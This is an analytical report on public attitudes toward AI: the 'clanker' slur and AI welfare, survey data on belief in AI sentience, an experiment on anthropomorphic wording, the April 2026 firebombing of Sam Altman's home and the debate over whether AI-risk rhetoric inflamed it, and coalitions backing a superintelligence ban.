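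If Hawking is right about consciousness, that settles the matter only for today's models. Some Reddit users worry that people are forming a habit of contempt that will be hard to drop if AIs ever come to have feelings. Treating such AIs as cold and empty would be much the same error as mechanistic dehumanization, although the victims wouldn't be human. The worry is speculative, but a few companies already act on something like it. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", effective from 12 November. *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Calling Claude a clanker when it gets something wrong would presumably not break the rule.

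Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, doesn't believe language models are conscious but thought the ban was probably a good idea. Musk went further and wrote that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". His test would be hard to apply, because a model trained on human writing can produce the words "I am in pain" whether or not it believes anything.

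Musk's remark also shows how concern for machines can make people trust a speaker less. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) contrasted the remark with the harm Novak thinks Musk did to Americans by cutting the federal government in 2025. A person can care about both humans and AIs, but Musk had called humanity a "biological bootloader" only days earlier, and a listener who heard both remarks could reasonably wonder about his priorities.

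Another reply is that these words can harm people even though the machine feels nothing. The clearest examples are terms adapted from slurs against people. A Mexican American who reads "wireback" will immediately recognize the original slur, whatever the writer thinks about robots.

The other version of this reply is about the person who uses the word. Mütt found many Reddit users arguing that talking this way makes someone a worse person. In its fullest form, the argument is that using slur-like words trains people in contempt, that this contempt spreads to how they treat others, and that the practice would be wrong even if it caused no harm. Hawking agrees at least that tormenting a chatbot reflects badly on the tormentor. Mütt noticed that this argument, unlike nearly all the others, rarely got a detailed rebuttal. He suggests it is hard to answer because, at its simplest, it is just the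 claim that people are being weird.

The lack of rebuttals on Reddit is not evidence that the argument is true, though. Experiments would have to test whether contempt spreads, and none seems to have done so for "clanker". *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites work by Guingrich and Graziano suggesting that ascribing consciousness to an AI can carry over into how people treat each other. If so, the effect of an insult may depend on how the speaker imagines the machine. Swearing at a phone menu is probably no more practice in cruelty than swearing at a printer. The skits are probably more likely to encourage cruelty, because their audience is meant to picture the robot as somebody's boyfriend and then enjoy his humiliation. Kim and McGill also found in experiments that machines with apparent feelings made other people seem slightly less human, so even affectionate jokes that give robots feelings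 might have that effect.

### How many people think AIs have experiences

The chance that an AI could be wronged will influence public debate only if enough people take it seriously. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, has surveyed Americans about this since 2021, asking whether any AIs are sentient, roughly meaning able to have feelings. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2021 and 2023 results, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) covers those from 2024. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) has the latest results.

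In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead. They put the same questions to the public and to researchers who had published at major AI conferences, and defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling the world from a single point of view.

| Date | Who answered | Do any AIs have experiences now? |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 US adults | 18% yes |
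| April–July 2023 | US adults, in samples of 1,169 and 1,099 | About 20% yes |
| May 2024 | 825 US adults | Median probability 5% |
| May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | Median probability 1% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 US adults | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% unsure |
| 2026 | Nationally representative US adults | 17% yes |

Most people therefore don't think today's chatbots are conscious, but many aren't sure. They are much more open to the possibility that future AI will be. The public's median probability rose to 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100, and the researchers' rose to 25 and 70 percent. In the 2024 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, 35 percent thought sentient AI was possible, 25 percent thought it wasn't, and 40 percent didn't know.

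Americans' sympathy for AIs has fallen, while their belief in AI sentience has stayed level. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who agreed that sentient AIs should be treated with respect dropped from 75 to 64 percent, and support for standards to protect their welfare dropped from 59 to 51 percent. In 2026, 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. "Clanker" spread during this period, but so did chatbots and worry about jobs, so the word may be a symptom of the change rather than a cause, or unrelated to it.

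Some of these percentages depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The Sentience Institute found 69 percent support for banning the creation of sentient AI, but when Dreksler and colleagues asked the public about a government ban on AIs with subjective experience, only 31 percent agreed and 41 percent disagreed. Part of the gap is probably because the Sentience Institute has usually counted "somewhat agree" as support and left out people with no opinion, whereas Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint. Neither figure reliably predicts how people would vote on an actual bill.

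### Testing human-like wording

People who write about AI often argue over milder language than "clanker", such as the verbs "thinks" and "decides". Critics say these verbs mislead the public into overestimating AI systems and worrying about the wrong things. This is separate from Bender's objection to describing people as machines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes readers' views.

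Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers, and then answered questions again. After removing people who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 participants.

Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each technology, one group's text used anthropomorphic language and the other's did not. The anthropomorphic text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer text referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Recommenders were "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms"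 in the other. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

The questions fell into five groups:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm: the user, the developer or the AI itself
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace human workers such as doctors and teachers
- how well safety testing can prevent harm
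- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

From these the researchers calculated 13 outcomes. They judged each one with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

A value of 5 means the results are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one. A value near 1 means the data are inconclusive. This is useful here because an ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect, even when its result isn't significant.

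With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last, how good AI would be at teaching. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence that wording changed views about AI teachers. For recommendation systems, it favored no effect on ten and was inconclusive on three. These results are fairly good evidence that replacing "thinks" with a more mechanical phrase does little to change a reader's opinions within an hour, though there could still be an effect too small for a study of this size to detect.

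The warning articles did change some views. Afterwards, readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the first view had changed as if it hadn't, and about 37 times as likely for the second. Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text claims may matter more than its style.

That conclusion is plausible, but the warning clearly moved only two outcomes. Opinions about responsibility barely changed for users and developers, and the overall score for replacing workers barely changed either. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophic risk. The change in confidence about testing is also less certain than it looks. Participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order, and there was no comparison group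 for the warning. The later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the warning. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between wordings, where both groups got the same questions, or the result about society, which came from a single repeated question.

The researchers also asked participants to describe a picture of someone chatting with a bot, to see whether the texts they had read would lead them to describe the bot in human terms. The anthropomorphic texts made no clear difference. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the warning articles increased such language, but their Bayes factor is 2.7, and they call a slightly larger one elsewhere weak.

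### "Mere tool" and "alien mind"

Writers on AI accuse each other of swaying the public with loaded descriptions. Calling a model a "mere tool" supposedly makes people complacent, and calling it an "alien mind" supposedly frightens or dazzles them. Hou and colleagues didn't test either phrase, but their results should make people more skeptical of claims that a few words have such large effects.

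The phrases can also be assertions. Someone who says that AI is only a tool may be claiming that it has no goals and can't act against its owner. In an experiment with 256 participants, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) described an AI to some of them as having feelings, emotions and moods. A reader who accepts that description has learned something new about the AI, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content of their texts the same. An effect of that new information wouldn't contradict their finding. A writer who wants to rebut "alien mind" should therefore probably argue about what the systems can do instead of objecting to the wording.

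Hou and colleagues' participants may also have been unusually hard to sway. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to a Prolific sample and a more representative one, 64 percent of the Prolific participants had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the others. The Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. People who have used chatbots may pay little attention to whether an article says chatbots think.

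The study can't show what happens when people read such language every day for years. Small effects could accumulate, or readers could stop noticing the words. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, more people came to see AI as having emotions and feelings between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 that increase had disappeared, and belief in sentient AI had hardly changed. If years of reading that AI "thinks" and "understands" had a large cumulative effect, one might expect these beliefs to have become more common. But people were also using the systems, reading criticism of them and hearing "clanker", and these influences could have canceled each other out.

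These findings provide little evidence about contempt, because the texts were polite and the researchers never asked what readers thought of whoever wrote them. A word can change people's opinion of the person who said it without changing their opinion of AI.

### What contempt might cost critics of AI

Nobody appears to have measured whether insulting AIs or their users reduces support for campaigns to restrain AI. Any estimate is an inference from polls and from studies of other conflicts.

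Insults to users seem the more damaging kind, because there are so many users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of US adults used chatbots, and that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May survey that 65 percent of adults had used a language model in the past week and 69 percent expected AI to weaken bonds between people, so many users must share the critics' worries. Among users, 39 percent said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers. These users might welcome a campaign for slower development, but they would be less receptive if its supporters called them bot lickers.

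In Schumacher-Rutherford and Muddiman's experiment with campus speeches, readers blamed a whole party for one speaker's insults, which suggests that the damage could spread beyond the speaker. But Democrats and Republicans already see themselves as opposing sides, while most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe don't see themselves as part of any group and may assume that the insult is meant for somebody else.

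Contempt for the machines themselves probably alienates fewer people. Few Americans believe that today's AIs can feel, so few will think that "clanker" wrongs anyone. The exceptions include advocates of AI welfare, a small group but potentially useful allies. Someone who fears creating a being that suffers and someone who wants robots off the sidewalk could both support a ban on sentient AI, but the first might not want to sign a petition that appears alongside a joke about "wirebacks."

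Critics of AI would lose little by avoiding the jokes, but they might lose more by adopting the welfare advocates' language. Because 85 percent of Americans want AI to stay subservient, a campaign that spoke warmly about the interests of machines could get the reaction that Musk got from Novak. Critics can leave the moral status of machines open and still refuse to insult the people who use AI.

Some of the critics on Reddit have warned each other that slur-like words make their side look bigoted or unserious, and that screenshots of people ranking "AI slurs" give their opponents a chance to play the victim. Their opponents do circulate such screenshots, but it is unknown whether seeing one has changed any undecided person's mind.

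## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over who inflamed it

Critics of AI may lose some goodwill by calling a robot a clanker. In April 2026, people who warn about AI faced the far more serious accusation that their warnings had led a young man to try to kill Sam Altman.

### The attack and the charges

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, but no one was injured. Soon after 5 a.m., police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away.

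The FBI's allegations come from a sworn statement by an agent, Villalobos, in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Villalobos writes that surveillance video appears to show Moreno-Gama at both places. At the headquarters, he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

Police also found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. In the first part, Villalobos writes, Moreno-Gama said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing, and he listed names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter for Altman to read if he survived, saying that Moreno-Gama would take his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Moreno-Gama seems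 to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college that day.

A statement like this only has to show good grounds for an arrest, and Villalobos says it leaves out facts that weren't needed for that. The defense has had no chance to answer it at trial.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law. California prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes. According to Newsday (2026), the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

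The authorities and the defense describe the attack very differently. In Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), District Attorney Brooke Jenkins calls it "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". An FBI official quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) says it was planned and targeted. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), the accused man's public defender, Diamond Ward, says the man was having an acute mental health crisis and calls the case "a property crime at best". Both sides could be partly right, since people in a psychotic state can still plan.

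In June, police were investigating whether the suspect had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they wanted to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and police had not established one.

At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, reports that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were not pursuing diversion at that point. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that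 they have enough evidence for a trial.

Two days after the firebombing, at about 1:40 a.m. on 12 April, there was gunfire near Altman's home. Police arrested two people in their twenties for negligently discharging a firearm and seized three guns. The Next Web (2026) cites a San Francisco Standard report that a car stopped in front of Altman's property and its passenger appeared to fire a round. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in Fox News' *Two arrested possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* that the incident had no connection to Altman and nothing indicated his home was the target. Calling it a second attack on him goes beyond the evidence.

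### Who blamed whom

Altman published a blog post on the afternoon of the attack, with a family photo that he hoped might dissuade the next person from attacking his house. A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long profile that questioned whether people could trust him. Altman called it "incendiary" and wrote that someone had warned him it was making things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had brushed the warning aside. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as writing that he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

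There is little evidence that the profile influenced Moreno-Gama. He had checked into a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, which leaves little time for the article to have prompted his trip. The writings that Villalobos describes are about extinction, whereas the profile was mainly about Altman's honesty. The profile could still have strengthened a decision Moreno-Gama had already made, but nothing public shows that he read it.

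Other people blamed the warnings about extinction, and *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes three of them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of what she calls AI panic, read Moreno-Gama's Discord posts and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, connected the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" of "the Doomers" and said that spreading such ideas has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

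Weiss-Blatt thinks constant talk of doom can push vulnerable people toward violence even if nobody suggests it to them. This psychological claim might be true. Krishnan's claim is about logic, and it fails because "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" doesn't by itself lead to attacking Altman. A person would also have to believe that killing him would stop everyone from building it, that lawful methods can't work, and that murder is an acceptable way to reduce a risk. The book's title makes the first of these harder to believe, because if the danger comes from anyone building a superintelligence, killing one chief executive leaves his competitors free to continue.

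In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton condemned the attack as morally wrong and useless, but found it odd for Altman to ask people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" given his own rhetoric about AI. In 2015 Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More recently he had compared his work to the Manhattan Project. Even in his post after the attack, he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

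Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, doesn't accuse these executives of causing the firebombing. He thinks their warnings were honest and that the public has begun to believe them. If telling people that AI may end humanity makes a speaker partly to blame for violence, then Altman is also partly to blame for the attack on his own home, which hardly anyone would accept. Lehane could answer that Altman also promised great benefits and never told people that extinction was nearly certain. That is a real difference in tone and frequency, but it only supports a complaint about how people warn, and Lehane had criticized the ideas themselves.

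Newton and Wright also blame a sense of powerlessness. Altman's post urged people to work through democracy, but Newton points out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and for weaker European rules, and had backed an Illinois bill limiting its own liability. He expects people to be much less likely to turn to violence if they believe votes and laws can rein in AI companies. Wright adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political group that opposes various AI regulations and the candidates who support them. He sees no reason to consider Yudkowsky's arguments a bigger cause than the impression that rich people are keeping those arguments from getting a fair hearing.

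If they are right, telling the public that AI's arrival is inevitable, as successionists such as Sutton openly do, could be risky too, because it implies that peaceful opposition is pointless. But Newton and Wright have even less evidence about Moreno-Gama than Weiss-Blatt, who can at least point to what he wrote about extinction. Nothing in the complaint shows that he followed lobbying in Illinois or had given up on Congress.

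Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, supports a more general version of their argument. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he recalls that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, objected to the unrestrained introduction of technology, which was disrupting their lives, and not to technology itself. He says they turned to violence after nobody listened. He thinks dismissing AI's opponents as technophobes can breed resentment and, at the margins, extremism. He also says it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign against AI.

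### How the campaigners replied

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had posted in online forums belonging to two protest groups. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, uses civil disobedience. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

PauseAI said that he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and written 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message sounds ominous after the attack, but on its own it could refer to ordinary political action, such as phoning a senator.

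Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman that she was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when the questions began. She said people were smearing her group. She also said PauseAI had always prohibited violence, and that it vets volunteers and controls its messaging to avoid any association with extreme views.

According to Stop AI, Moreno-Gama introduced himself on its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. The exchange suggests that he was already thinking about violence and understood the group wouldn't welcome it. A defender of the group could say that it discouraged him as clearly as anyone could. Weiss-Blatt could reply that a forum about human extinction is where such a person would go.

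Her best evidence is another incident, which involved a founder of an activist group rather than a stranger who had joined a forum. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and had then disappeared. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence. Elmore had earlier expelled both men from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

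These expulsions show that the groups enforce their rules, but also that some people find the rules too restrictive and leave. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organizing is more important after the attack because it will "give people something other than violence to do". She may be right about most people who are frightened of AI. Protesting may well calm some people by giving them company and a task, but keep others thinking about extinction every day.

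Yudkowsky had stated his view of violence long before the attack. In a 2023 article for Time magazine, he proposed an international ban on large AI training runs, which governments would have to enforce even if that meant bombing a rogue data center. When readers accused him of calling for violence, he answered that he meant force used by states only against those who broke an agreed law, and that he rejected violence by individuals. Similarly, a person can want the police to stop bank robbers without wanting citizens to shoot them. A frightened reader might still remember how urgent he sounded and forget that he was proposing a treaty.

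### When a warning becomes an accusation

Most warnings about AI describe a threat from a machine and don't dehumanize anyone. But under Benesch's criteria for dangerous speech, a claim of mortal danger can matter more than an insult. This is a reason to take Weiss-Blatt's concern seriously, even though PauseAI doesn't call anyone vermin.

Moreno-Gama's document doesn't seem to dehumanize Altman either, at least in the passages Villalobos quotes. Its author tells Altman to redeem himself, which makes sense only if Altman has a conscience. If the document is authentic, it fits Rai and colleagues' account of moral violence better than the idea that attackers must first stop seeing their victims as human.

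A warning about a technology gives nobody a target by itself, because someone who wants to attack a person also needs to know whom to blame. Consider four statements that a speaker might make about AI:

- Superintelligent AI could kill everyone.
- AI companies are building something that could kill everyone.
- The heads of these companies know this and don't care.
- The heads of these companies are murderers, and somebody has to stop them.

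The first statement describes a danger. The second adds that people are responsible for it, which is hard to avoid if the speaker wants governments to regulate those people. The third accuses them of a bad motive, and the speaker usually can't know whether the accusation is true. The fourth treats a possible future harm as a crime somebody has already committed, and a listener could take "stop them" in more than one way. A speaker can move from the first statement to the fourth in a minute without noticing, and each step makes the speaker sound braver. But the second statement is enough to argue for regulation, and the accusations in the third and fourth mostly add a reason to hate someone.

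By this standard, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional warning that names nobody. The New Yorker's profile of Altman did accuse a person, as journalism about powerful people often must. It quoted an acquaintance who called him a "sociopath", which is closer to mechanistic dehumanization than most predictions of doom are. But the chance that a reader is dangerous is not a good reason for reporters to stop investigating the head of a company.

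Wright thinks it obvious that people aren't morally responsible for acts their words provoke if they neither support those acts nor meant to encourage them. He still thinks it fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make terrible acts more likely, since conscientious people can use the answer to change how they speak.

The second point is sensible, but the first goes too far. People are often responsible for unintended harm that they could have foreseen and easily prevented. Someone who publishes an executive's home address beside a prediction of doom can't escape blame by adding that he opposes violence. Someone who sincerely publishes evidence that AI is dangerous is in a very different position. If she is right, keeping quiet could lead to many deaths, and she can't warn the public without also reaching unstable people. We don't blame an epidemiologist when a frightened person attacks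 a laboratory, if she described the risk accurately.

Accuracy matters a great deal here. A speaker who privately thinks extinction is 10 percent likely, but tells audiences it is certain to get more attention, adds fear that the evidence doesn't support. Sincerity isn't a complete defense, because a sincere speaker can still be careless. Yudkowsky sincerely believes that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. The people who blame him for the firebombing would do better to argue that he is wrong about this, because if he is right, a somewhat greater risk of isolated violence is a weak reason for silence.

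Speakers can also reduce the risk without weakening the warning. Along with it, they can say what lawful action they want, explain why violence would make things worse, and criticize decisions without guessing at wicked motives. These precautions take little effort, so they are worth taking even if they rarely make a difference.

### "Doomer", "decel" and the Antichrist

Advocates of caution get labels too, and the attack changed how some people used them. Fortune called the suspect "a 20 year old AI doomer" in the web address of its article *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Lehane used "the Doomers" for people who write and campaign peacefully. The word thus covered both a man accused of attempted murder and a large group of researchers and protesters, most of whom want new laws. Lubrano warned against conflating such people.

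"Doomer" is usually mild. Wright jokingly calls Yudkowsky "Doomer-in-chief" in an article that mostly defends him. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' word for people who want to slow AI down. It presents caution as hostility to progress and sounds like "incel", the term for men who resent women for not sleeping with them. Both words belittle people without denying that they are human.

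"Cult" comes closer to dehumanization than "doomer" does, because it implies that people in the AI safety movement repeat what a leader tells them and no longer think for themselves. A speaker could also mean it as a factual claim about how the group treats its members. But calling the movement a cult doesn't answer its arguments, because people in cults can be right about things.

Lehane's remark about a "dark view of humanity" is also a kind of label, since it accuses people who say they want to save humanity of thinking badly of it. Matteo Wong and Paris Marx made much the same accusation about Altman's comment on training a human. Each side evidently considers contempt for people one of the worst faults it can find in the other.

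Peter Thiel went much further in four private lectures on the Antichrist, which he gave in San Francisco in September and October 2025. In recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world before its end. Thiel had argued in his interview with Ross Douthat that summer that such a ruler would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe, until frightened people accepted a world government that promised to keep them safe.

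Part of this is an ordinary political argument. A global authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might become tyrannical, and safety advocates need an answer to that. But invoking the Antichrist demonizes the people who disagree. Like the Nazi propaganda that Smith discusses, it portrays them as a mortal threat, with great cunning and an evil purpose. The resemblance is in the form of the accusation, since Thiel didn't call for violence. A listener who took him literally would think Yudkowsky was helping to bring about the worst tyranny in history. If apocalyptic ideas have consequences, as Lehane says, Thiel's could too.

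The effect of such labels on listeners has to be inferred largely from other conflicts. Name-calling mostly backfired in Dusso and Perkins's experiment, which would suggest that "doomer" and "decel" do little damage to safety advocates. But reporters now use "doomer" as an ordinary word, so it is no longer just a rival's insult. It may do damage by influencing whom people group together. A reader who first meets the word in a story about a firebombing could associate the next petition for a pause with that violence, without ever thinking of the word as an insult.

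### What one attack can show

One case can give good evidence of what a person was thinking. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he was thinking about extinction when he planned the attack, and Weiss-Blatt is at least right that ideas about AI had something to do with it.

It can't show what he would have done if he had never heard those ideas. If Ward is correct that he was psychotic, the illness may explain why he became violent, and the warnings only why he chose Altman. Delusions often draw on whatever frightens the surrounding society. In another decade he might have attacked someone else, or hurt nobody because no other fear gripped him as strongly. A psychiatrist who had examined him could judge this better, but would still be guessing.

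One case also can't show how often such rhetoric leads to violence. Weiss-Blatt started with an accused attacker and read back through his posts, and in hindsight nearly anything can look like a warning sign. To judge how dangerous the rhetoric is, we would need to know how many people heard the same warnings and did not become violent. That number must be enormous, since the heads of the largest AI companies have been giving such warnings for years. The risk per listener is therefore tiny, although a message that reaches millions can still contribute to a few attacks.

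About a week before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "no data centers". Platformer describes both attacks as part of the same rise in violence over AI. But people object to data centers because of electricity bills, water and noise, and the note didn't mention extinction. If the note reflects the shooter's motive, people can become violent over AI for reasons that have little to do with Yudkowsky.

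Anti-technology violence also has a much longer history. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs because he thought industrial technology was destroying human freedom. Lubrano says people hostile to technology often see it as a single system of interdependent parts. Lubrano adds that AI brings their fears together because governments and employers use it in war and to monitor workers and protesters. To someone who thinks this way, a chief executive and a local politician may seem part of the same enemy. Fear of extinction is one of several things that can lead people to this view.

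Researchers would need many cases to separate these causes. They could check whether threats against AI companies rise after prominent warnings, or after layoffs, lobbying victories and new data centers. This would be difficult because all of these have been increasing together. Researchers also have no natural barrier, like the hills that blocked radio broadcasts in parts of Rwanda, between Americans who have heard that AI may kill everyone and those who haven't.

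## Coalitions, messages and public trust in people who warn about AI

Well before the attack on Sam Altman's home, people who warn about AI had started looking for allies outside AI research. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

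Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as supporters of the ban. The Future of Life Institute's press release, which it reposted in March 2026 as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), adds the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope. A later newsletter from the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, including some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

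People can sign a sentence this short for different reasons. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was angry about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But in the same press release, Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence.

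Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting from 100 the 5 percent who supported unregulated development in a poll the institute released that day. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 64 percent of adults opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, 16 percent were in favor and another 16 percent were in between. A 64 percent majority is already large, and inflating it gives opponents an easy reason to doubt the institute's other numbers.

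The institute then helped make the coalition more permanent. In January 2026, organizations met for three days in New Orleans to agree on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which they published on 4 March. Its 33 principles cover human control, monopolies, children, liberty and the legal liability of AI companies. The endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and Humans First. Some critics of AI's present harms also signed, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

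*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) also describes Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign on which the institute planned to spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

Signing an open letter is weak evidence of commitment to what it asks for. According to Dawn, Elon Musk was among more than 30,000 people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he later created his own AI lab.

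### Robots as a common out-group

One psychological theory could explain why the word "human" might unite such different people. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport pointed out that everyone belongs to groups of many sizes, from a family to a nation to the species, and that people become more inclusive when they have a larger group in mind. Samuel Gaertner and his colleagues later developed this into the common ingroup identity model, which predicts that people will treat outsiders better once they see them as members of a larger shared group.

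Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, proposed that robots could remind people that they all belong to one group, humanity. A Christian and a Muslim, for example, may seem less different from each other when compared with a robot. They tested the idea in six studies with about 3,000 participants in total.

The first was a survey of 181 people. Those who were more anxious about robots were somewhat less anxious about immigrants and about people of other races, religions and sexual orientations (*r* = −.18). But before running their regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average from that person's answers. This helps compare people who use a scale differently, but it can also create a negative relationship by itself, because someone who is above their own average on one question has to be below it on others.

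In one experiment, 323 people read an article claiming either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a passing fad. Out of four groups, those who read about the takeover named an average of 0.38 that they wouldn't want as neighbors, compared with 0.59 among those who read about the fad. The difference was barely significant (*p* = .048), and without a neutral article for comparison, we can't tell whether the takeover story reduced prejudice or the fad story increased it.

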